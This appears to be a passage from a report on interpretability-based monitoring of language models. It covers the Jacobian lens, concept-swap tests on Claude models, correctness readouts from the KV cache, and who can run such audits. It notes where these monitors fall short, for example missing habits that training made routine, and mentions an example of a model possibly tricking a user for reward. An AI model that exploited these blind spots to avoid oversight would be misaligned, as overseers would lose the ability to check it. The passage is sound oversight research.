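The Jacobian lens is much cheaper. It improves on the logit lens by correcting for how a vector changes between a middle layer and the last one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how small changes to a vector at layer $\ell$ affect the model's final vectors at the same and later positions. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gave one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer, which translates the vector before the usual last step:

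$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,N(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The result ranks the words that the vector makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The two methods can agree closely. Brauer and colleagues found that their accuracies were within two points of each other on sums that DeepSeek V3 computed over filler tokens.

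Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts inside the model to test whether it uses what the lens shows. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally represents "spider" and answers 8. When they replaced the "spider" component with "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

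In another swap, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and internally replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, but only the answer about the author depended on it. Routine skills apparently don't depend on what the lens reads, so the lens might miss a bad habit that training had made routine.

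The lens also shows only concepts that fit in a single token, and it doesn't show how they relate. An auditor who saw only a list containing "user", "trick" and "reward" could not tell who was tricking whom. The output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts but don't call it sufficient for monitoring.

### Readouts from the cache alone

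A provider could save work by reading the keys and values it already stores. *Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the cached value vectors over all layers, then uses how much the result changes from token to token to predict whether an answer is right. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, for the better of two versions of each method. The figures for full activations come from earlier work on a slightly older Llama model.

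| Model and test | Cache | Full activations | Model's confidence in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TheoremQA | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2 7B, MATH | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2 7B, TheoremQA | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

The cache did better than full activations in three of the four cases. Its lead over the model's own confidence is less impressive than it looks, because Qwen2's confidence had an AUC of 0.05. That means Qwen2 was nearly always more confident when it was wrong, so reversing the score would give 0.95 and beat the cache.

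Xing and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate a question's difficulty from the cache, and had Qwen3-8B skip long reasoning on easy questions. On 500 mathematics problems, this cut the average output from 4,150 tokens to 727 and lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 57.8%.

The averaged cache was a poor general summary of a text's meaning. It sorted texts by topic far better than random numbers on one dataset (59% against 7%) but worse on another (35% against 52%). Averaging discards much of what the cache holds, so these results don't show that the cache lacks the information. Xing and colleagues did not test whether a cache readout could detect misbehaviour.

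### Who can run these checks

API customers get text, and often not all of it. Anthropic's customers see at most a summary of Claude's reasoning. The Beam report uses GLM-5.3-Flash for comparison partly because that model exposes its full reasoning. Even outsiders who only want to read text therefore depend on what a provider shows them.

Only whoever runs the model can read its activations. Anthropic can use autoencoders to audit Claude before release, but its customers cannot repeat the audit.

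Outside auditors can read an open model's activations themselves, but for a closed model they need the company's cooperation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained autoencoders for several open models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring models' internal states, added the Jacobian lens in July 2026, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. A customer who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company receives only text. But if they have every token and know exactly which weights the host uses, they can rerun the conversation on their own machine and read the activations there.
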